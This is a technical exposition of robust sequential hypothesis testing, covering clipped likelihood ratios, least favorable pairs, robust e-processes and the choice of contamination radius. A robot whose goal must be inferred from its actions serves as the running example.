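By the definition of TV distance, no distribution in a TV neighborhood of model A can give the event more than its probability under A plus ε. A* is model A with probability ε moved from the actions clipped from below to those clipped from above. The event includes every action clipped from above and none clipped from below, so all of that probability moves into the event and A* reaches the maximum.

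In the robot example, there are only two such events to check. The ratio is above 1 only when the robot detours, and no behavior within 0.05 of model A has a detour rate above 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06. The ratio is at least 1 when the robot waits or detours, and under any such behavior their combined probability is at most 0.31 + 0.05 = 0.36. A* reaches both limits. At all other levels, the event is either certain (at or below c′) or impossible (above c″), so its probability is the same under every distribution.

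With contamination neighborhoods, the largest possible probability of the event is (1 − ε) times its probability under model A, plus ε. A distribution reaches this maximum when all its contamination falls inside the event, and A* puts all its contamination on the actions with the highest ratios.

Statisticians call this relation stochastic ordering. The clipped ratio is stochastically largest under A* among all behaviors in the neighborhood of model A, and a symmetric argument shows that it is stochastically smallest under B* among all behaviors in the neighborhood of model B. A* therefore makes wrong evidence against goal A as likely as possible, and B* does the same for wrong evidence in favor of goal A.

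The same pair is the worst for every level t. Equivalently, according to Fauß and colleagues, this least favorable pair minimizes every smooth f-divergence. An f-divergence measures how far apart two distributions are by averaging a convex function of their ratio, and KL divergence and TV distance are both examples. Because the same pair minimizes all the smooth ones, one can call it the hardest pair without naming a measure of difficulty. In TV distance, A* and B* are 0.19 apart, while the original models are 0.29 apart.

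### From one action to a whole sequence

The result for one action must be extended to cover a sequential test, which multiplies many ratios and stops at a time that depends on them. Saha and Ramdas prove the extension by running two robots on the same random numbers. One behaves like A*, and the other follows some behavior Q in the TV neighborhood of model A. At each query, a computer draws a number between 0 and 1. Each robot takes the action with the lowest clipped ratio if the number is low, waits if it is in the middle, and detours if it is high.

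Let Q be the robot that detours at 5% of queries. The two robots then act as follows.

| Random number | Ratio for Q | Ratio for A* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.64 to 0.65 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 0.65 to 0.94 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.94 to 0.95 | 1 | 4.17 |
| 0.95 to 1 | 4.17 | 4.17 |

Each robot has the right action probabilities, and at every query the ratio for A* is at least the ratio for Q. Stochastic ordering guarantees that such an arrangement exists for every Q in the neighborhood. The running product for A* is therefore never below the running product for Q.

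Suppose the product for Q reaches the upper threshold before the lower one, so that the test wrongly rejects goal A. The product for A* has stayed at least as high the whole time, so it must have reached the upper threshold at the same query or earlier, without touching the lower one first. In every run where the test wrongly rejects goal A for Q, it therefore also does so for A*. The chance of a wrong rejection under Q is thus at most the chance under A*, whatever the two thresholds are. For a one-sided test, the part about the upper threshold is enough. The same argument with B* covers the other error, wrongly accepting goal A when the robot has goal B.

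For tests with a fixed number of observations, the optimality of the clipped test follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. By this lemma, when two distributions are fully specified, no test with the same rate of wrong rejections has a lower rate of wrong acceptances than the likelihood ratio test. The clipped test is the likelihood ratio test for A* and B*, so no other test can improve on it for that pair. Both distributions lie in the neighborhoods, so they count toward the worst case of any competing test, and the clipped test has no higher error rates on any other behavior in the neighborhoods than on the pair. The clipped test is therefore minimax, meaning that no test with the same worst-case rate of wrong rejections has a lower worst-case rate of wrong acceptances.

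The comparison of the two robots works query by query, so Q may change over time and depend on earlier actions, as long as it stays in the neighborhood at each query given everything that has happened so far. Fauß and colleagues stress that independence is a result here rather than an assumption, because no pattern of dependence within the neighborhood produces more errors than independent draws from A*.

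Clipping does not help with the robot that makes one choice and repeats it forever. Once the robot has detoured, its behavior is at TV distance 0.99 from model A, far outside any useful neighborhood. The clipped product passes 100 after four detours instead of two, so the test still wrongly rejects goal A whenever the first choice is a detour. Clipping limits the evidence from each action, but a repeated action can still add up to any amount of evidence.

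### Which neighborhoods have a least favorable pair

Contamination and TV neighborhoods are special cases of a more general theory. Huber and Strassen (1973), in *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities*, start from the upper probability v(E), the highest probability that any distribution in the neighborhood gives to an event E. They call v a 2-alternating capacity if, apart from some technical conditions,

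v(E or F) + v(E and F) ≤ v(E) + v(F)

for all events E and F. If the upper probabilities of both neighborhoods have this property, a least favorable pair exists, and the minimax test is an ordinary likelihood ratio test between its two members. Huber and Strassen also show that the condition is in a certain sense necessary.

The robot's TV neighborhood illustrates the inequality. The upper probability of a detour is 0.06 and that of waiting is 0.35, which add up to 0.41. The upper probability of waiting or detouring is only 0.36, because the same 0.05 of probability cannot be added to both actions. The robot cannot wait and detour at the same query, so the second term on the left is zero.

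Neighborhoods defined by KL divergence generally have no least favorable pair of this kind, although KL divergence might seem a more natural choice because it determines the drift. Suppose the tester allows every behavior whose KL divergence from model A is at most 0.04 nats. The behavior with the most detours then detours at about 5% of queries. The behavior that goes on least often goes on at about 55% of queries, but it mostly waits at the rest and detours at only 1.4%. The first behavior maximizes the probability of "detours" and the second maximizes the probability of "waits or detours", so no single distribution is worst at every level. In a TV neighborhood, the same shift toward detours maximizes both probabilities.

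According to *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2026), minimax tests exist at every sample size for contamination and total variation neighborhoods, but for divergence-based neighborhoods they are guaranteed only in the limit of large samples.

A tester who knows more about some actions than others can use a density band, a neighborhood that sets a lower and an upper limit for the probability of each action. Suppose the tester is confident that a robot with goal A detours at no more than 3% of queries, and allows every other probability in both models to be off by up to five points. The least favorable ratio for a detour is then 0.25/0.03, or about 8.3, so a detour counts for twice as much as with the TV pair. Fauß and colleagues recommend density bands to practitioners and note that many no longer know of them. The bands require a separate, defensible limit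 for every action, which may be hard to provide for an agent with many actions.

The theory also depends on having only two hypotheses. Suppose a third candidate, goal C, makes the robot wait most of the time. Among behaviors close to model A, those with extra detours are hardest to tell from goal B, and those with extra waiting are hardest to tell from goal C, so no single version of model A is least favorable against both. Fauß and colleagues report that for three or more hypotheses, no useful neighborhoods have a set of distributions that is least favorable in this strong sense. The tester can still compare goal A with each rival separately, using a different least favorable pair each time, but the chances of a wrong rejection then add up across the comparisons.

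### Thresholds and the length of the test

Huber's theorem identifies the behavior with the highest error rate for given thresholds, but it does not give that error rate. As Saha and Ramdas point out, Huber did not explain how to set the thresholds for a chosen α. Wald's argument shows that if the robot behaves like A*, the clipped test with an upper threshold of 100 has at most a 1% chance of rejecting goal A. No other behavior in the neighborhood has a higher chance. Saha and Ramdas prove a more general version that is valid at any stopping time.

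The clipped test keeps the optimal expected length of Wald's test only for agents that follow A* or B* exactly. The test may take longer to reach a verdict on a behavior that produces fewer errors than A*, so the pair need not be the worst case for the length of the test.

An example with very loose thresholds shows how this happens. Suppose the clipped TV test stops when the product reaches 2 or 0.5. Each move along the route multiplies the product by 0.703, so two moves bring it to about 0.49 and lead to acceptance. Any detour before that leads to rejection. The test takes 2.73 queries on average for a robot that behaves like A* and 2.84 for one that follows model A exactly. A third robot, also 0.05 from model A, moves along the route at 64% of queries, waits at 35% and detours at 1%. It rarely causes a wrong rejection, but the test takes 3.05 queries on average because the robot waits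 more often, and waiting gives the tester no evidence.

The difference between the two kinds of worst case matters less as the thresholds move apart. The length of the test then depends mainly on the drift, and stochastic ordering makes the drift under A* the least favorable one in the neighborhood. *On Robust Sequential Analysis* (Augustin and Pöhlmann, 2001) reports that Huber extended the minimax result, under some additional conditions, to sequential tests in this limit, where both error probabilities go to zero.

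Quang (1985), in *Robust Sequential Testing*, proved a similar theorem for a different limit, in which the two models approach each other and the neighborhoods around them shrink at a matching rate. Under regularity conditions, Wald's test between the members of Huber's pair is asymptotically minimax, and the pair is asymptotically least favorable for the expected number of observations. The theorem requires the largest error probabilities not to exceed 1/2 in the limit. It applies best when two goals lead to nearly the same behavior, so that tests are long and each action provides little evidence. The robot's two models are far apart, so the theorem offers little direct support in that case.

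For a long time, researchers had no general method for designing sequential tests that are exactly minimax in both errors and length. Fauß, Poor and Zoubir (2018), in *Minimax Optimal Sequential Hypothesis Tests for Markov Processes*, derived sufficient conditions for such tests. They argue that the definition of robustness should include length, because a test that avoids errors by running indefinitely is of little use. Their criterion is either a weighted sum of the expected length and the error probabilities, or the expected length subject to limits on the errors.

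In these tests, the least favorable distributions depend on the data so far. In the robot example, a detour prolongs the test when the running product is just above the lower threshold, because it moves the product back up, but when the product is just below the upper threshold, a detour ends the test and waiting prolongs it. The behavior that delays the decision most therefore changes with the product, even when both original models assume independent actions. The method also works for more than two hypotheses, where Huber's approach fails. But the tester must compute a different pair or set of distributions for each state of the test, instead of two clipping points at the start.

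These results cover only behaviors inside the neighborhoods. If an agent's behavior falls between them, the test can take much longer. A robot with a detour rate of about 13.9% and an unchanged waiting rate of 30% belongs to neither TV neighborhood, and the log of its clipped ratio has zero drift. With thresholds of 100 and 0.01, an estimate that ignores overshoot gives about 60 queries for this robot, compared with about 32 for one that behaves like A*. The Kiefer–Weiss problem is to design a test that minimizes the longest expected duration, including such intermediate cases. Augustin and Pöhlmann show by example that finding the best test for the least favorable pair does not solve the robust version of this problem. Their own solution, which is optimal as the error probabilities go to zero, estimates the action probabilities from the record and compares that estimate with the best-fitting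 distribution in each neighborhood.

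## Robust e-processes that hold at any stopping time

Huber's sequential test runs until the clipped product reaches one of two thresholds fixed in advance. Someone monitoring an agent may have to stop sooner, or may want to continue past the planned end. The ordinary running product keeps its error guarantee in both cases when model A is exactly right, because each new factor then has a mean of 1. For the guarantee to hold under every behavior near model A, each factor needs a mean of at most 1 under all of them. Saha and Ramdas turn a clipped likelihood ratio into such a factor.

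### Scaling the clipped ratio

Let r(x) be the likelihood ratio of action x, clipped at c′ and c″, and let E_A[r] be its mean under model A. The new factor is

e(x) = r(x) / (E_A[r] + ε·(c″ − c′)).

The tester starts a running product M at 1, multiplies it by e(x) after each action, and rejects goal A when M reaches 1/α. The denominator of e(x) is an upper bound on the mean of the clipped ratio for any behavior within total variation distance ε of model A.

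For the robot, we can use the clipping points from the contamination neighborhood of radius 0.05, which are 0.656 and 4.79. The mean under model A is then

0.69 × 0.656 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.01 × 4.79 = 0.801.

The clipping range is 4.13, and 0.05 times that is 0.207, so the denominator is about 1.007.

| Action | Likelihood ratio B/A | Clipped ratio | Factor e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes on | 0.58 | 0.656 | 0.651 |
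| Waits | 1 | 1 | 0.993 |
| Detours | 30 | 4.79 | 4.756 |

Three detours in a row take the product to about 108, enough to reject goal A at the 1% level. Waiting, which used to be neutral, now lowers the product by 0.7%.

Dividing by 1.007 is necessary in a long test. If the robot behaves like the TV neighborhood's A*, with detours at 6% of queries, the undivided ratio has a mean of 1.007, so the expected value of the running product would reach about 2.05 after 100 queries. With the TV neighborhood's clipping points, 0.703 and 4.17, the denominator is exactly 1, so the division has no effect.

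### Why the product is a supermartingale

Take any behavior Q within TV distance ε of model A. The mean of the clipped ratio under Q differs from its mean under model A by

E_Q[r] − E_A[r] = Σ (Q(x) − A(x))·r(x) = Σ (Q(x) − A(x))·(r(x) − c′).

The second equality holds because the probabilities in Q and in A both add up to 1, so subtracting a constant from r makes no difference. The term r(x) − c′ lies between 0 and c″ − c′. An action that is rarer under Q than under model A therefore contributes zero or less to the sum. An action that is more common under Q contributes at most c″ − c′ times its extra probability, and all the extra probability together equals the TV distance, which is at most ε. Hence

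E_Q[r] ≤ E_A[r] + ε·(c″ − c′),

and dividing by the right-hand side gives E_Q[e] ≤ 1.

Now let Qₙ be the distribution of the robot's nth action given everything that has happened before it. The product Mₙ₋₁ is already known at that point, so the expected value of the next product is

Mₙ₋₁ × (mean of e under Qₙ) ≤ Mₙ₋₁,

provided Qₙ lies within ε of model A. Probabilists call a process that cannot rise on average, given its past, a supermartingale. The product is therefore an e-process, and by Ville's inequality the chance that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α for every behavior in the ball. The tester can also divide 1 by the highest value M has reached so far. The result, capped at 1, is a p-value that remains valid however often the tester looks at it.

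The proof does not use model B or Huber's equations for the clipping points, so any rival model and any two clipping points with c′ below c″ give a valid test. A poor model B only slows the test down, but too small a radius can cause wrong rejections.

### Which changes in behavior the guarantee covers

Saha and Ramdas call their assumption adaptive contamination. Before each observation, an adversary looks at all the earlier ones and picks any distribution within ε of the tested model, and the observation is drawn from that distribution. The adversary's choices can change every time and need not converge or average out.

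This covers many common ways an agent's behavior can depart from the model. The old charging routine may take over at 5% of queries one week and at none the next. The robot may make mistakes only when the battery is low, or it may follow model A until its first detour and detour at 6% of queries after that. It may also copy its previous action at 5% of queries, since that is contamination with a share of 0.05.

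The limit applies to each query separately, given the past. A robot that copies its previous action at half of all queries violates this limit, because after one detour its behavior is at a distance of about 0.5 from model A. The extreme case is a robot that repeats its first choice forever, which no useful radius includes.

A hidden fault that lasts is harder to spot because the robot can look close to model A before the first query and move away from it later. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the robot's gauge is stuck near empty for the whole test, which makes it behave like model B. Otherwise it follows model A. Before the first query, the probability of a detour is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30, or 3.9%, so the robot is only 0.029 from model A. But if the first action is a detour, the chance that the gauge is stuck rises to 0.030/0.039, or 77%. The probability of a second detour is then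 23%, and the distance from model A is 0.22. The test eventually rejects goal A whenever the gauge is stuck, so it is wrong in at least 10% of runs at any α. If the gauge instead had an independent 10% chance of being stuck at each query, the probability of a detour would always be 3.9%, regardless of earlier actions, and the guarantee would hold.

"The past" must include everything the tester uses to choose queries or decide when to stop. If the tester can read the gauge before each action and queries the robot only when the gauge is stuck, the relevant behavior is that of a robot with a stuck gauge, which is 0.29 from model A even if the fault is rare.

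### Clipping again at each query

When the situation changes, the two models change too, so the tester recomputes the clipping points and the denominator. The proof still holds because it applies to each query separately. The tester may also choose the next situation based on the agent's earlier actions.

TV clipping removes most of the danger in active querying. In the earlier example, a full load lowered model A's probability of a detour to 0.001 and raised the ordinary ratio tenfold. With clipping at a radius of 0.05, the ratio rises only from 4.17 to 0.25/0.051, or 4.90. For a robot that detours on 5% of queries under either load, the ordinary test with full loads had a limit of 71% on wrong rejections instead of the nominal 1%. The clipped ratio for full loads has a mean of 0.996 under this robot's behavior, so the limit is again 1%. The tester also has less reason to insist on full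 loads, because if the robot follows model B, the evidence grows by 0.33 nats per query with a full load and 0.29 with a light one, compared with 1.49 and 0.80 in the ordinary test.

In some situations the two goals lead to nearly the same behavior. If the models are 2ε or less apart in TV distance, their neighborhoods overlap, and the equations for the clipping points of the TV neighborhood have no solution with c′ < c″. The tester can then set the factor to 1, which has the same effect as skipping the query.

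Saha and Ramdas also recompute the clipping when the rival is a set of models instead of a single one. Before each observation, they use the earlier ones to estimate which model in the set fits best, and they clip the likelihood ratio of that model to the tested one. A tester who suspects that the robot might be charging, patrolling or mapping the building could bet at each query on whichever of these goals has fitted best so far. Because the estimate uses only past actions, the rival is fixed before the next action, and the mean of the factor is still at most 1. The estimate should be robust, so that a few odd actions do not lead the tester to choose the wrong rival. For example, the sample median is a robust estimate of the mean of a normal distribution. In *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs*, Saha and Ramdas (2026) go further and test the ball against every behavior outside it.

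### How fast the robust evidence grows

If the robot follows model B exactly, the average gain in log evidence with the factors in the table is

0.40 × (−0.429) + 0.30 × (−0.007) + 0.30 × 1.559 = 0.294 nats per query.

The slowest growth within 0.05 of model B is 0.195 nats, which occurs when the robot goes on at 45% of queries and detours at 25%.

For any two models, Saha and Ramdas give a lower bound on the growth rate that holds for every behavior within ε of model B:

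growth ≥ D(B*‖A*) − 2ε·log(c″/c′) − log(1 + 2ε·(c″ − c′)).

The term D(B*‖A*) is the mean log of the clipped ratio for an agent that behaves like B*, the member of the least favorable pair near model B. The agent's true behavior and B* are both within ε of model B, so they are at most 2ε apart. As in the proof above, this difference lowers the mean log ratio by at most 2ε times the log ratio's range, log(c″/c′). The last term bounds how much the division lowers the mean log ratio. The clipped ratio has a mean of 1 under A*, and model A is at most ε from A*, so the ratio's mean under model A is at most 1 + ε·(c″ − c′). The second part of the denominator adds another ε·(c″ − c′), so the whole denominator is at most 1 + 2ε·(c″ − c′).

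The bound is loose for the robot unless the radius is very small.

| Radius | Lower bound on growth | Slowest growth near model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.28 | 0.195 |
| 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| 0.001 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At a radius of 0.05, the bound is too loose to rule out that the evidence shrinks, although direct calculation shows that it grows steadily. The bound is mainly useful for showing that the growth rate tends to 0.80, the optimum when model A is exactly right, as the radius goes to zero. This happens because the clipping points move out to the smallest and largest likelihood ratios and both penalties vanish.

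With infinitely many possible actions, the largest ratio may be infinite, but ε·(c″ − c′) still goes to zero if the KL divergence is finite. Huber's equation for the upper clipping point implies that ε·c″ is at most the probability, under model B, that the ratio exceeds c″. If the KL divergence is finite, very large ratios must be rare under model B, so this probability goes to zero as c″ grows. The same equation implies that c″ is at most (1 − ε)/ε for any two models. At a radius of 0.05 this bound is 19, so no action can by itself cause a rejection at the 1% level, however improbable it is under model A.

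### Least favorable pairs give optimal e-values

An earlier version of Saha and Ramdas's paper used the scaled factor even for two fixed models. The current version proves that the likelihood ratio of any least favorable pair is an e-value without scaling. The ratio is never negative, so its mean equals the area under the curve of its probability of exceeding each level t. By stochastic ordering, this probability is highest under A* at every t, so the mean is also highest under A*, where it equals 1.

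Saha and Ramdas also show that this e-value has the best possible worst-case growth rate, D(B*‖A*). Any e-value for the whole neighborhood of model A is also an e-value for A*, and no e-value for A* can grow faster than D(B*‖A*) if the robot behaves like B*. For the robot's TV neighborhoods, this worst-case rate is 0.198 nats per query, compared with 0.195 for the scaled factors. But if the robot follows model B exactly, the scaled factors grow a little faster, at 0.294 against 0.287.

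A tester who might have to stop early could care more about avoiding very low e-values than about a high average growth rate, and so prefer a smaller bet. Such a tester could minimize the average of 1/M instead of maximizing the average of log M. Saha and Ramdas prove that, for a family of such criteria, the best worst-case e-value comes from the same pair. When the criterion is the average of 1/M, this e-value is the square root of the ratio, divided by the mean of that square root under A*. The robot's TV factors of 0.70, 1 and 4.17 become 0.87, 1.04 and 2.13. Going on then lowers M by less, but a detour also raises it by less, and the worst-case growth rate falls to 0.14.

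### Goals with more than one policy model

A tester often cannot specify a single policy model for goal A, for instance because β is unknown. The hypothesis then contains many models, and the robust hypothesis contains a neighborhood around each of them. If the original hypotheses have a least favorable pair, the tester only needs neighborhoods around the two members of that pair, because, according to Saha and Ramdas, the least favorable pair of those neighborhoods is also least favorable for the whole problem.

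Suppose the tester knows only that β is at least 0.66 under goal A, and leaves model B unchanged. A lower β means fewer moves along the route and more detours, so β = 0.66 is the hardest case to tell from model B. In that case, the agent goes on with probability 0.61, waits with probability 0.35 and detours with probability 0.04. Clipping with a TV radius of 0.05 gives factors of about 0.80 for going on, 0.85 for waiting and 2.86 for a detour. The test's error guarantee then holds for every β of at least 0.66 and every behavior within 0.05 of the corresponding model. The worst-case growth rate drops from 0.198 to 0.116.

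Sometimes no model is the hardest in every respect. Suppose goal A allows two styles of driving, model A and the cautious robot's, which goes on at 49.4% of queries, waits at 50% and detours at 0.6%. Model A has more detours, but the cautious robot has more queries at which it either waits or detours. There is then no least favorable pair, so Saha and Ramdas use the reverse information projection, which is roughly the mixture of the tested models from which the rival has the smallest KL divergence. The ratio of the rival to this projection is the fastest-growing e-value when the models are exact. To make it robust, they clip the ratio and divide it by the sum of ε·(c″ − c′) and the largest mean of the clipped ratio under any of the tested models.

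In the example, the projection is model A, because mixing in the cautious style increases the divergence. The clipping points are the same as before. The clipped ratio has a mean of 0.801 under model A and 0.853 under the cautious style, so the denominator is 0.853 + 0.207, or about 1.06. The factors fall to 0.62, 0.94 and 4.52, and the growth rate under model B falls from 0.294 to 0.244. But the test now remains valid even if the robot switches between the two styles from one query to the next and departs from either by up to 0.05.

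For hypotheses without a least favorable pair, Saha and Ramdas show that, under some conditions, the growth rate of their test approaches the non-robust optimum as the radius goes to zero, and they report that simulations agree with the theory. They do not prove that the test is the best at a given radius.

### Error exponents against an adversary who sees the past

*Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Modak, Bakshi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much an adversary who contaminates the data adaptively gains from seeing earlier observations when tests are long. Each of the two hypotheses is a closed, convex set of distributions over a finite number of outcomes. Before each observation, the adversary sees all the earlier ones and picks any distribution from the true hypothesis's set. The tester may stop at any time and must then choose one of the hypotheses. The paper gives its results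 as error exponents, which measure how fast the error probabilities shrink as the test gets longer. An exponent of 0.2 means that the error probability falls roughly like exp(−0.2n) over n observations.

The test uses the closest members of the two sets, as measured by KL divergence. Since KL divergence is not symmetric, there can be two such pairs. Let A₁ and B₁ be the members that minimize D(B₁‖A₁), and A₂ and B₂ those that minimize D(A₂‖B₂). The test keeps two running products. The product of the ratios B₁/A₁ is evidence against goal A, and the product of the ratios A₂/B₂ is evidence against goal B. The verdict depends on which product reaches its threshold first.

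Because A₁ is the member of its set closest to B₁, the ratio B₁/A₁ has a mean of at most 1 under every distribution in that set. The product of these ratios is therefore an e-process, and with a threshold of 1/δ the chance of wrongly rejecting goal A is at most δ whatever the adversary does. The test is also fast, because the mean log of A₂/B₂ is at least D(A₂‖B₂) under every distribution in goal A's set. An adversary can't make the evidence grow more slowly than that on average. Both arguments also apply with the goals exchanged.

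If both error probabilities must be at most δ, then as δ goes to zero the expected length of the test against the worst adversary is about

log(1/δ) / D(A₂‖B₂) when the agent has goal A, and log(1/δ) / D(B₁‖A₁) when it has goal B.

Modak and colleagues prove that no test does better on either measure. They prove the lower limit using only adversaries who pick one distribution and keep it. So, to first order, seeing the past gives the adversary no advantage in long tests.

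They also consider a tester who must finish within n observations with high probability. A single test can then make the chance of wrongly rejecting goal A shrink with exponent D(B₁‖A₁) and the chance of wrongly accepting it shrink with exponent D(A₂‖B₂). In a test with a fixed number of observations, raising one exponent lowers the other.

The third version divides the log of each error by the expected length of the test under the corresponding hypothesis. The tester can raise one exponent while lowering the other by setting the two thresholds unequally. Raising the threshold for rejecting goal A makes wrong rejections rarer without lengthening the test much when the agent has goal A. But it lengthens the test when the agent has goal B, which lowers the other exponent in the same proportion. The product of the two exponents therefore cannot exceed D(B₁‖A₁) × D(A₂‖B₂), and the tester can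 achieve every combination with exactly that product.

These theorems require that no distribution in either set rule out an outcome that another allows. The TV ball of radius 0.05 around model A fails this condition because it includes robots that never detour. The contamination neighborhoods satisfy it because every action keeps at least 95% of its probability under the model. Huber's pair minimizes the divergence in both directions, so the same pair works for both products. With a deadline, the exponents for the robot are 0.27 for wrongly rejecting goal A and 0.18 for wrongly accepting it. The tester could make the TV neighborhoods satisfy the condition by requiring every action to have a probability of at least 0.1%. This would not exclude A* or B*, and the exponents would be 0.20 and 0.14.

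The exponents describe only long-run behavior, so they give rough estimates for tests as short as the robot's. With the contamination neighborhoods and a 1% limit on each error probability, the estimate for a robot with goal B is 4.61/0.265, or about 17 queries. The product can overshoot its threshold by up to the factor from one detour, which adds as many as six queries.

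## Choosing the radius and paying for it

Huber's test and the robust e-processes allow model A to be wrong, but only by at most ε. A tester who chooses a TV radius of 0.05, for example, claims that a robot with goal A never has more than a 6% chance of detouring, whatever it did before. The tester has to justify the radius, and a larger radius makes the test slower.

### What a larger radius costs

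The table gives the estimated number of queries the clipped TV test needs to reject goal A at the 1% level, ignoring overshoot. In the worst case, the robot has goal B but behaves like B*, the member of B's neighborhood that is hardest to tell from goal A. The last column assumes that the robot follows model B exactly.

| Radius | Ratio for a detour | Queries, worst case under goal B | Queries, exact model B |
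|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 14.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.05 | 4.17 | 23 | 16 |
| 0.10 | 1.82 | 125 | 41 |
| 0.14 | 1.07 | 11,000 | 380 |
| 0.145 | 1 | no test works | no test works |

The two neighborhoods begin to overlap at a radius of 0.145, half the total variation distance between the models. At that radius, both contain a robot that goes on at 54.5% of queries, waits at 30% and detours at 15.5%. Rubio and Víšek, in *Discriminability of Robust Test Under Heavy Contamination*, point out that this limit does not depend on the number of observations.

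Just below the limit, a test is possible but very slow. A* and B* are 0.29 − 2ε apart in TV distance, and when that distance is small, the evidence per query is roughly proportional to its square. A radius ten times closer to the limit therefore requires about a hundred times as many queries. At a radius of 0.1445, the test would take about 1.1 million queries. Rubio and Víšek study tests in which the distance to the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of observations n grows, while the risk of error stays fixed.

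Contamination neighborhoods require fewer queries than TV neighborhoods of the same radius. At 0.10, the worst case takes about 43 queries instead of 125. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that a test for TV neighborhoods of radius ε never needs more than a constant multiple of the observations required for contamination neighborhoods of radius 2ε. They prove similar results for subtractive contamination, where some observations go missing selectively, as when a robot's log loses some entries.

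### When the radius is too small

A tester might choose a radius of 0.05 for a robot whose charging habit takes it further than that from model A. The next table gives the limit on wrong rejections at a nominal 1%, calculated from Wald's root. In every row the robot waits at 30% of queries.

| Detour rate | Distance from model A | Ordinary test | Clipped test, radius 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.05 | 31% | 1% |
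| 8% | 0.07 | 61% | 4% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 100% | 14% |
| 12% | 0.11 | 100% | 41% |
| 14% | 0.13 | 100% | 100% |

The clipped test fails gradually as the detour rate rises, until its drift turns positive at about 13.9%, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary test. Lowering α is a poor remedy because, for the robot that detours at 12%, the tester would need a nominal α of roughly one in 20 billion to bring the limit down to 1%.

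In tests with a fixed number of observations, a given mistake in the contamination level has a larger effect as the sample grows. Víšek (1986), in *Influence of Contamination Level Deviations on the Test Error Probabilities*, calculated how much a robust test's error probabilities can change when the statistician misestimates that level. For models that move closer together as the sample grows, the effect of a small mistake grows with √n, so the effect stays bounded only if the mistake shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

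A radius of 0.11 would cover the robot with the 12% detour rate, but using it for both goals raises the worst case to about 212 queries. The two radii need not be equal. Huber's solution for TV neighborhoods assumed equal radii, and *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* derives the clipped test for unequal ones. In a one-sided test, goal B's radius affects only the speed, so a tester can guess it without risking the error guarantee. With 0.11 for goal A and 0.02 for goal B, the worst case takes about 45 queries. The neighborhoods meet only when the two radii add up to 0.29.

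### When a tiny change in the radius matters

The number of observations the robot needs rises smoothly with the radius, but Vallinayagam and colleagues show that this is not always so. They consider the smallest fixed number of observations at which the two worst-case error probabilities add up to at most 1/10. Up to a constant factor, this number is 1 divided by the squared Hellinger distance between the members of the least favorable pair. The squared distance is the sum, over all actions, of the squared difference between the square roots of the action's two probabilities.

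Their example has three actions and a small number u.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | ½ − 10u | ½ + 8u | 2u |
| Second model | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| First model's worst case, TV radius u | ½ − 9u | ½ + 8u | u |
| Second model's worst case, TV radius u | ½ − u | ½ | u |

Without contamination, action 3 is rare, but observing it once rules out the second model, under which it never occurs. Action 3 contributes 2u to the squared distance, while the other two actions together contribute only about 82u². At radius u, action 3 has the same probability in both worst cases, so observing it doesn't help distinguish them. The squared distance falls to about 64u², and the test needs on the order of 1/u² observations.

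If the radius is smaller by an amount δ, action 3 keeps probabilities of u + δ and u − δ, which adds about δ²/u to the squared distance. Let δ = u^(1+t), with t between 0 and 1/2. As u shrinks, δ becomes negligible relative to u, yet the test needs only on the order of 1/u^(1+2t) observations instead of 1/u². The zero in the second model isn't needed, because probabilities of 3u and u for action 3 lead to the same jump. So no general method can turn every test that tolerates a radius of ε into one that tolerates 1.01ε by increasing the number of observations by only a constant factor.

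Too small a radius can make the test fail outright. Suppose the second hypothesis is true and the agent behaves like its worst case at radius u, but the tester has designed the test for u − δ. Action 3 is now no more probable under one hypothesis than under the other, but the test still counts it as evidence for the first. The average log ratio in favor of the first hypothesis is then roughly

(2/3)·δ³/u² − 128u².

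If the first term is larger, the drift has the wrong sign, and the probability of the wrong verdict tends to 1 as the record grows.

These effects are large only when u is very small. If u is one in a million, shrinking the radius by 5% reduces the required number of observations about fortyfold, and underestimating the radius by about 6% is enough to reverse the drift. If u is one in a thousand, shrinking the radius by 5% changes the number of observations by only about 5%, and it takes an underestimate of about 55% to reverse the drift. The danger is greatest when two goals lead to nearly the same behavior and differ mainly in one very rare action.

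Vallinayagam and colleagues also show that if the radius is at most a ninth of the squared Hellinger distance between the original models, the test needs as many observations as without contamination, up to a constant factor. The robot's models have a squared distance of 0.24, so this covers radii up to about 0.027. At that radius, the worst case takes 13 queries instead of six.

For larger radii ε, up to a quarter of the TV distance d between the models, increasing the radius by at most ε²/8 changes the required number by no more than a constant factor. At a radius of 0.05, that margin is only 0.0003. Over the same range of radii, the required number always lies between 1/d and 1/d², up to constants. This result is more useful for the robot, because the two values are about 3 and 12, which leaves little room for a jump.

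A tester may know only that the radius lies in some range. The neighborhood for the largest radius contains all the others, so the best worst-case test is the one for that radius. If the robot's radius could be anything from 0.01 to 0.10, the tester has to plan for 125 queries, even if eight would have been enough.

### Why the agent's own record cannot supply the radius

A tester who estimates the radius from the choices of the agent under test has to assume the agent's goal first, which is the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. For the robot that detours at 12%, the policy model is off by 0.11 if the goal is A and by 0.18 if the goal is B.

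Cho, Luo and Gao (2025), in *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*, give a simpler example. Suppose 10% of a long series of yes-or-no observations are yes. The true rate may be 10% with no contamination, or it may be zero with 10% of the observations replaced by yes. If the contamination level is unknown, a confidence interval has to include both rates, so it is at least 10 percentage points wide however long the series is.

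With other kinds of data, more observations help, but very slowly. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024), by Luo and Gao, studies the mean of normally distributed data in which a share ε is arbitrary. If ε is known, the best interval has a length of about 1/√n + ε. If ε is unknown, the length is about 1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)). With 10,000 observations and ε = 0.01, these expressions give 0.02 and 0.80, ignoring constants. Halving the term 1/√(log n) would require raising n to its fourth power. Cho and colleagues show that some extra length remains necessary even if the data contain no contamination, because the statistician cannot rule it out.

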